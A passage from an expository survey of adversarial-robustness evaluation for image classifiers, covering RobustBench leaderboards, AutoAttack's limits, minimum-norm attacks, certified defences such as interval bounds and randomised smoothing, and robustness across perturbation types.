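On the adversarial leaderboards, the attacker has white-box access and a fixed $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ perturbation budget. Other leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog, where there is no attacker and a model's score is its average accuracy over a fixed set of distortions.

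Each adversarial board has a column for the AutoAttack score and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result anyone has reported to the organisers with any valid attack. The ranking follows the second column, which is the tighter of the two upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

### The boards in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 listed 98 robust networks and, for comparison, one ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the large network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. The table combines this leaderboard with the CIFAR-100 leaderboard from the same month and with the tables that Croce and colleagues distributed with their software in May 2026.

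| Images and budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Wide convolutional network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Wide convolutional network, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Wide convolutional network, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

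Small differences in rank mean little. The software's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images, and on a test of that size the leader would beat the runner-up, which scores 59.56%, by only six images. An overall score also hides large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ attacks reduced accuracy especially sharply on CIFAR-10's deer class.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard is no longer a complete record of the field. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counts 98 robust networks on it, none published after 2024. Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2025 with a transformer that is not listed.

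Nineteen of the 98 networks rank below the one by Mądry and colleagues. Some were built with other aims, such as fast training or small size, but four that their designers presented as defences have a robust accuracy below 2%.

### What a fixed test misses

The k-Winners-Take-All network had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop, after the gradient attacks had run. A black-box attack should not improve on white-box attacks by so much, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. An adaptive attack reduced another network of this type to 0.16% accuracy.

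This case led them to add a warning to AutoAttack. If Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the program reports that the result may be unreliable and the leaderboard flags the entry. One other entry on the CIFAR-10 board has the flag. It is an existing network with an added component that solves a differential equation, and it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples transferred from the original network lowered the score to 64.20%.

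The warning misses some cases. MeanSparse is an operation inserted into a finished network, where it replaces hidden-layer values close to their average with the average. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, apparently a new record, and no warning appeared. But like rounding, MeanSparse has zero slope wherever it flattens the values. APGD with BPDA, which replaces that slope with a useful one, lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse.

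The same thing happened on two other networks. One had 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without MeanSparse, 72.08% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, and 68.94% with MeanSparse under the adapted attack. For the other, on CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%. A few points of apparent progress at the top of a leaderboard can therefore come entirely from making the standard attack slightly less effective. Ranking the entries by AutoAttack alone still puts the wrong network first, and *VanillaBench* does this when it calls the MeanSparse network the most robust.

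Designers can overfit a defence to AutoAttack without intending to. A team that tries twenty variants and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score selects for robustness, but also for anything else that makes AutoAttack fail. Croce and colleagues foresaw this, so they ask for outside attacks.

For 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, the best known accuracy (the lowest under any reported attack) is the same as the AutoAttack score. For another 12, the two differ by less than 0.4 points. This agreement would be strong evidence that AutoAttack's scores are accurate if people had tried hard to break every network with other attacks, but for many entries it may only mean that nobody has reported another attempt.

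Attacks can over-fit too. Researchers have tested so many attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues that, when RobustBench started, the best two results on it differed by only 0.03 points. A better result on that network is weak evidence that an attack will do better against other defences. RobustBench's public collection of trained networks gives attack designers many more to test on.

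### Cost and possible replacements

An image that withstands all of AutoAttack goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 black-box queries, while one that fails at once takes almost no computation, so the most robust networks take the most computation to test. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted the passes through the network for a full CIFAR-10 test. A network with 65.9% robust accuracy took 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes, compared with 3.1 million and 2.3 million for one with 1.35%.

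Their alternative, A³, saves computation in two ways. It begins each run with a few steps that push the logits in a randomly chosen direction, which gives more varied starting points than random noise on the pixels. After the first run, it favours directions similar to those that led to adversarial examples on that network. It also sorts the remaining images by loss before each restart and drops those with the lowest loss, at first a tenth of them and eventually 97%, so that the rest get more steps. Dropping an image can only make the network look more robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound.

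Across 47 networks, A³ used on average about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes, and every score was lower. The average difference was only 0.1 points, which suggests that other gradient attacks would find few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses on ordinary adversarially trained networks. On four defences whose published scores had been more than 20 points too high, the reduction in forward passes was much smaller, at less than a factor of three.

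Croce and colleagues had promised to adopt any attack without tunable settings that consistently beat AutoAttack with similar compute. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, A³ meets this condition, at least on CIFAR, but the boards still use AutoAttack. They also omit some A³ results. For example, A³ lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy to 53.01%, but the board still lists 53.08% as the best known figure.

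In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests a single perturbation budget, uses a fixed amount of computation, and does not show how far its result is from the best that known attacks could do. Their attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation on each image, as FAB does, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. One is a version of APGD that shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

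They divided a limited number of passes among these attacks by starting with none and repeatedly giving more to whichever attack brought the largest improvement per additional pass. They chose sets of attacks this way using 17 networks, then tested those sets on 13 others. The score measures how close a set comes, over the whole range of budgets, to the result of running every attack in their collection at full length, with 100% meaning that it matches that result.

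With 12,000 passes per image, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for $\ell_1$, on 12 for $\ell_2$ and on 10 for $\ell_\infty$. For $\ell_2$ they did as well with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The $\ell_\infty$ advantage is slight, with average scores of about 99.6% and 99.2%. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because AutoAttack was designed for one budget at a time and Scionis and colleagues had to build its curve from ten separate budgets.

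All the attacks in their collection follow gradients, and all the networks they tested had gone through adversarial training, which leaves gradients usable. Their method has no black-box search such as Square Attack, so it would probably overestimate the robustness of a network like k-Winners-Take-All, and it could not trigger RobustBench's warning.

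## Bounding the distance to the nearest adversarial example

A leaderboard score depends on a chosen perturbation budget. An evaluator can avoid that choice by measuring the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for large networks, but a successful attack gives an upper bound and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

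For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the minimum distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake:

$$r^*(x) = \min \left\{ \|\delta\|_p \; : \; f(x+\delta) \ne y, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d \right\}$$

It is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong. An image counts as robust at budget $\epsilon$ if its distance is greater than $\epsilon$, so the distances give robust accuracy at every budget at once:

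$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\left[r^*(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

Take two invented networks, A and B, and five test images. The distances are in $\ell_\infty$, in steps of 1/255.

| Network | Distances of the five images | $\epsilon = 0$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 6, 14, 18 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 5, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |

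Each curve starts at the network's clean accuracy and drops by a fifth at each distance. B is ahead at every budget below 9, the two tie between 9 and 10, and A is ahead from 10 until its curve reaches zero at 18. A leaderboard would rank B first at a budget of 8 and A first at a budget of 12.

The area under a curve equals the average distance, because each image adds a fifth of its distance to the area. For example, an image at distance 6 raises the curve by a fifth over a width of 6. The areas are 8.2 for A and 8.4 for B.

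### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation in 2013, but it was slow and used the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner replaced that loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For a target class $t$, their Euclidean attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( \max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t, \; 0 \right),$$

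where the logits $z$ are those of the perturbed image. The second term is zero once the target class has the largest logit, and from then on only the distance matters. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, the attack writes each one as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts $w$.

The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between a small perturbation and a wrong label. Suppose only one pixel value can change, by $\delta$, and the target class trails by $1 - 5\delta$, so a change of 0.2 is just enough. With $c = 0.04$, the minimum of $\delta^2 + c \max(1 - 5\delta, 0)$ is at $\delta = 0.1$ and the label stays the same. With $c = 0.08$ or more, the minimum is at $\delta = 0.2$. On a real network, a very large $c$ also gives worse results, because the search then follows the steepest route to the wrong label and ignores the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore search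 for the smallest $c$ that works, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search per image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

That comparison also shows why cross-entropy is a poor choice here. Its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. On MNIST, with random target classes, the average distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the difference of logits.

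The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened output probabilities of another. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took a faster route that needs no trade-off constant. For a linear two-class score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the nearest point on the boundary has an exact formula:

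$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2} \, w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of 1, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of $w$, or 1/5. For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point on the boundary this approximation gives, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each wrong class this way and moves towards the nearest.

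If the score along a line is $1 - 6\delta + 5\delta^2$, which reaches zero at 0.2, DeepFool's first step goes to 0.167 and its second to 0.199. If the score is $1 - 4\delta - 5\delta^2$, also zero at 0.2, the first step goes to 0.25. The label has changed by then, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance that is a quarter too large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and may miss the minimum.

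On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length and took 1.1 seconds each to compute. The L-BFGS attack's perturbations averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds each. FGSM's averaged 12%, but the comparison is unfair to FGSM because it is designed for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and had to use the same budget for all images.

A later method, the fast minimum-norm attack or FMN, combines PGD with a moving budget. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, alternate between two operations:

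1. Adjust the budget. Before the attack has found any adversarial example, it sets the budget by a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, it shrinks the budget by a small fraction whenever the current image fools the network and enlarges it by that fraction whenever it does not.
2. Take a projected gradient step, within the current budget, that lowers the true class's lead over the best wrong class.

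With a fraction of 5%, if the attack succeeds at 0.100, it next tries 0.095, and if it fails there, it tries just under 0.100. The fraction decays during the run, so these swings get smaller near the boundary. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has seen.

On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN came within 10% of its final Euclidean distance after 28 forward passes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 67. With settings tuned for each image, the median distance after about 1,000 passes was 0.61 for FMN and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner distance was about 10% larger, so it overstated the network's robustness. FMN is still in use, and the minimum-norm version of APGD that Scionis and colleagues built in 2026 uses FMN's rule for adjusting the perturbation budget.

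The distance any of these attacks finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the attack's curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

### The best of a pool of attacks

Since every attack gives an upper bound, an evaluator can run many attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. The curve these distances produce is the pool's attack frontier. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built frontiers from 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each attack by how close its curve came to the frontier.

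Suppose the distances of network A above are the frontier, and a single attack finds distances of 0, 3, 8, 16 and 20. An attack that always failed would leave accuracy at 80% up to 18, where the frontier ends, giving an area of 14.4 under the accuracy curve. The frontier's area is 8.2, and the single attack's is 9.0, with the distance of 20 capped at 18. The single attack therefore reduces the area by $14.4 - 9.0 = 5.4$ out of a possible $14.4 - 8.2 = 6.2$, a score of 87%.

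Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 passes per image. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the best attack for each norm scored between 92.9% and 98.4%. One implementation of DeepFool scored 41% under $\ell_2$ and 47% under $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_\infty$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5%, slightly below FGSM with a search over budgets. The limit partly explains the Carlini–Wagner result, since that attack normally takes 10,000 steps for each value of $c$.

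Two implementations of the same attack can also perform very differently. Under $\ell_1$, the original code for APGD scored 91%, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The library's version made five random restarts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code fell far behind another library's version under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ because the original used cross-entropy by default and the library used the DLR loss. The result of comparing a new attack with an old one may therefore depend on the default settings of the code used.

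Scionis and colleagues used the same score to choose their sets of attacks. At 12,000 passes, these sets usually came closer to the frontier than AutoAttack did. The advantage is smaller at the single budgets that leaderboards use. The table compares the two on the 13 networks that were not used to choose the attacks.

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
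|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remains slightly better under $\ell_\infty$ at the usual budget, as expected, because its designers built it for that kind of test. The largest gain over AutoAttack was under $\ell_2$ on ImageNet, where the new set of attacks reduced one network's robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. The new sets also cover $\ell_0$, where they can't be compared with AutoAttack, and scored at least 98.1% on every held-out network.

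### Rankings that change with the budget

The curves of real networks also cross, as the invented ones do. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten $\ell_2$ budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

In one case, a network trained on generated images for the $\ell_\infty$ budget kept 71.1% accuracy at the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, while Maini and colleagues' network, trained on several perturbation types, kept 58.9%. At larger $\ell_2$ budgets, Maini and colleagues' network is more accurate.

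These counts probably overstate the problem for an ordinary leaderboard. The 20 networks include some trained for $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, while a leaderboard for one norm usually contains networks trained for that norm. Ranks also change easily at the ends of the curves, where many networks have nearly the same accuracy and 1,000 test images are too few to distinguish them. Under $\ell_\infty$, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order reversed above the standard budget, so most rank changes under that norm seem to happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

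They propose instead to rank networks by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that has, on each image, the largest distance any network in the collection achieved. This is equivalent to ranking by average distance. It avoids choosing a budget but relies on another judgement, that raising one image's distance from 5 to 10 counts as much as raising another's from 20 to 25. At distances that large, the perturbation may also change what people see.

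### What known attacks cannot settle

An attack that scores 100% against a frontier has only done as well as the whole pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, the frontier is too high and the score doesn't show this. Pintor and colleagues point out that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Scionis and colleagues pool only gradient attacks, so their frontier could be too high for any defence that masks its gradients.

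Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new network with 4,000 passes first, and rejecting it if its curve is already below the curve of an established network attacked with 12,000. More passes can only lower the new network's curve, so they wouldn't reverse the result. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. To prove that one network is more robust than another at some budget, an evaluator needs an attack on the weaker network and a lower bound for the stronger one.

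### Interval bounds

A certificate supplies that lower bound. It is a proof that no perturbation smaller than some radius changes the label of a given image. Certified accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof covers $\epsilon$. True robust accuracy then lies between two measurable figures:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

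*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the right-hand figure as a ceiling on what even a perfect verifier could prove.

The simplest certificates come from interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, its outputs before the ReLU lie between

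$$W\mu + b - |W|\rho \quad \text{and} \quad W\mu + b + |W|\rho,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero.

Consider an image with two values, $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, and a network with two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

Here $m$ is the true class's lead over the other class, so the classifier is correct when $m > 0$. On the original image, $m = 1.0 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The table shows the intervals for two $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

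| Quantity | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Lower bound on $m$ | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Certificate | yes | no |

Interval bounds fail to certify a budget of 0.1, although no adversarial example exists within that distance. The bound combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, and no image can have both values. While both neurons are active, $x_1$ cancels out and $m = 2x_2 - 0.5$, which is at least 0.1 at this budget. The true minimum distance is 0.15, but interval bounds can certify only up to 0.075.

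Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the pixels. CROWN, for example, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the output to the pixels, so that terms like $x_1$ can cancel. In this example it is exact up to $\epsilon = 0.1$, because neither neuron's input changes sign within that range. A complete verifier splits each ReLU whose input could have either sign into its active and inactive cases. Given enough time, it always finds the right answer, but the number of cases can double with each such ReLU.

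### Networks trained to be provable

Interval bounds on an ordinary network usually become too wide to prove anything, because the ranges grow at each layer. Certified training teaches the network to keep them narrow. It computes the smallest lead over each other class that the bounds allow the true class, and applies the cross-entropy loss to those leads. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimizes a lower bound.

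At large perturbation budgets, training on loose interval bounds works better than training on tighter bounds. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that training on an earlier kind of linear bound kept the weights small, which they suspect restricts the network too much. They also found that a network adapts to the bound it trains on. For a small MNIST network trained on interval bounds, at a budget of 0.3, interval bounds certified 89.3% of test images, while CROWN, which is usually tighter, certified only 34.7%.

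The paper's own method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers, which take little compute, and a CROWN-style backward pass for the output. For most perturbation budgets, it relies on the backward pass early in training, when intervals are loosest, and gradually switches to intervals alone. The table gives results for the paper's largest network. The three rows at 8/255 differ in how much weight training gave to the ordinary loss on clean images.

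| Images and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 200-step PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.2% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.5% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, most weight on clean images | 54.5% | 34.3% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, less weight, falling to none | 44.7% | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, no weight on clean images | 46.0% | 34.6% | 33.1% |

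RobustBench lists the network with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.24% proved robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore lies between the last two figures, a range of 0.4 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. Most of the gap after PGD came from the weakness of that attack, since AutoAttack lowered the upper bound by 1.65 points and left a gap of only 0.4.

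That certainty comes with much lower accuracy. The network gets more than half of the test images wrong even without an attack, while the leading network on the same leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. Nobody has a useful proof for the leading network, so its true robust accuracy could in principle be much lower, though years of attacks on similar networks make that unlikely.

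The two-neuron example shows why certified training reduces accuracy. That network is robust because two large effects of $x_1$ cancel, but interval bounds do not account for cancellation. Certified training therefore steers a network away from weights that rely on it, even when they are both accurate and robust. The loss of accuracy grows with the perturbation budget because fewer such weights can be certified over wider input ranges.

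Recent methods lessen this drawback by combining the two kinds of training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network on PGD examples, then train a second network of the same design on a weighted sum of two losses. One measures how far the second network's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean image, and the other is the interval loss. Unlike the interval loss alone, the sum is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier computes them after training.

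Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy to date for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. Copying a teacher network's output probabilities gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than copying its hidden features. That is a large gain for this field, but certified networks are still well short of the accuracy of the best adversarially trained ones.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another kind of certificate limits how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the image by a distance $r$ never moves the vector of logits by more than $Lr$. Measured in Euclidean distance, the gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,r$, so the label is safe within the radius

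$$r = \frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{\sqrt{2} \, L}.$$

Once $L$ is known, computing this certificate takes a single forward pass. Multiplying all the logits by 10 also multiplies $L$ by 10, so it raises the network's softmax confidence without changing the radius.

Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. The usual shortcut is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector, but the product may be far higher than $L$. Suppose one layer triples the first value and keeps the second, and the next layer keeps the first and triples the second. Together they stretch every vector by exactly 3, but the product of their factors is 9. If the top logit leads the next by 1, using 9 instead of 3 reduces the certified radius from 0.236 to 0.079. The error compounds over many layers, so designers who want Lipschitz certificates build layers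 that cannot stretch a vector at all.

Training has to keep the network useful as well as stable, since a network that gives every image the same output is perfectly stable. Penalising large changes in output relative to the change in input is easier than ruling them out, but the penalty alone doesn't prove a bound on them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) penalises such changes between training images and randomly perturbed copies. It describes the resulting robustness as empirical, because an attacker may find a direction that the random copies missed.

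Networks built around Lipschitz bounds have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget and excludes it from its comparison of progress on ReLU networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval and Lipschitz bounds both depend on what happens inside the network. Randomised smoothing treats it as a black box. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

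$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\left[f(x + \eta) = k\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight certificate for this classifier. If the most common label has probability at least $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$, then $g$ keeps that label for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

$$r = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

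The proof uses the worst possible $f$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy images. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability $p$ before the shift, the one whose probability falls most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the label's probability after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, and for every other it is at least as high. The probability therefore stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

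With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$, more than the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "frog", the lower confidence limit for $p$, with a 0.1% chance of error, is about 0.897, and the certified radius falls to 0.63.

A smoothing certificate can be wrong. At an error rate of 0.1% per image, a test on 10,000 images may produce up to ten unjustified certificates on average. The evaluator can make the rate as small as desired by taking more samples or accepting smaller radii.

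Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91. With 1,000 copies the cap is 1.23. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the typical change to each pixel value is already half the full brightness range. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains an additional network to choose the noise level for each image. Training that network for ImageNet took about 500 GPU-hours.

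These limits help check new claims. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, at least five points above the methods it compares against. It also reports 8.5% at a radius of 2 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Under the standard formula, that would require the top label to have a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1, which no practical number of samples could establish. The 8.5% figure either comes from a different kind of certificate or is a mistake.

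Its ImageNet result is 32.7% at a radius of 1.5. For comparison, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a 2020 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training and certifies 45% at a radius of 1 and 28% at a radius of 2. The new result falls between those figures, so it isn't clearly an advance.

The smoothing methods with the strongest results on ImageNet use diffusion models to remove the added noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. The Gaussian-mixture method outperformed all the other methods in its ImageNet comparison except the diffusion-based ones, and it runs 9 to 12 times faster than they do.

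## Why robustness to one perturbation type fails against others

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one. The network classified 92.0% of clean test images correctly, and 71.0% under the attack it had trained on. When the attacker could choose either $\ell_\infty$ noise or an $\ell_1$ perturbation of size up to 7.8 for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. In a separate test, the attacker could choose either $\ell_\infty$ noise or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels, and accuracy fell to 8.7%.

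Robustness carried over better in the opposite direction. A network trained on the $\ell_1$ attacks had 66.2% accuracy against those attacks and 53.4% under $\ell_\infty$ noise. But a network trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, no better than a network with ordinary training.

### Measurements across types

How much less robust a network appears against a second perturbation type depends on the attack budgets, since any network looks fragile if the second budget is large enough. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore tested 32 attacks of five types, each over a range of budgets, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They chose each range so that training against the smallest budget reduced clean accuracy only slightly, and the largest budget either defeated even adversarially trained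 networks or confused people.

One of the five types was elastic deformation, which moves pixels smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber. Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy under those attacks but lowered it under the other four types. Rescaling the budgets cannot explain this result, because the same change in training moved the accuracies in opposite directions. Kang and colleagues also found that $\ell_2$ training gave slightly lower accuracy than $\ell_\infty$ training under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy under all other attacks.

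The individual accuracies in that study are probably too high because its attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. Tramèr and Boneh also found the study's $\ell_1$ attack weak.

More recent tests show the same pattern. The table gives accuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at the usual perturbation budgets. The second and third networks have the same design and come from the same group.

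| Network trained against | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, with generated images | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$, ResNet-18 | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| $\ell_2$, ResNet-18 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| $\ell_1$ | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| $\ell_0$ | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

Years of progress on the $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard have done little to improve robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks. The first network correctly classifies two thirds of the images under the attack it was trained on, but only about a ninth under $\ell_1$. The ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_2$ attacks is 13.5 points less accurate under $\ell_\infty$ than the one trained on $\ell_\infty$, but almost 38 points more accurate under $\ell_1$. The network in the last row was trained on $\ell_0$ attacks and gained no protection against $\ell_1$, which is odd because both attacks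 tend to make sparse changes.

The training norm alone doesn't determine how robust a network is to other norms. Scionis and colleagues also tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained for $\ell_\infty$, with an $\ell_1$ budget of 40. Five kept between 34.5% and 40.9% accuracy, and the other five between 1.7% and 8.6%. Two networks with almost the same $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, 46.0% and 45.2%, kept 36.0% and 8.6% under $\ell_1$. Scionis and colleagues do not isolate the cause of these differences.

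### Dual norms

A linear score $w \cdot x$ shows why the types conflict. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the section on FGSM found that the attacker can change the score by at most $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, a unit of change costs the same on every pixel value, so the attacker does best to spend it all on the value with the largest weight. The score then changes by $\epsilon \max_i |w_i|$. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, both are cases of one formula:

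$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

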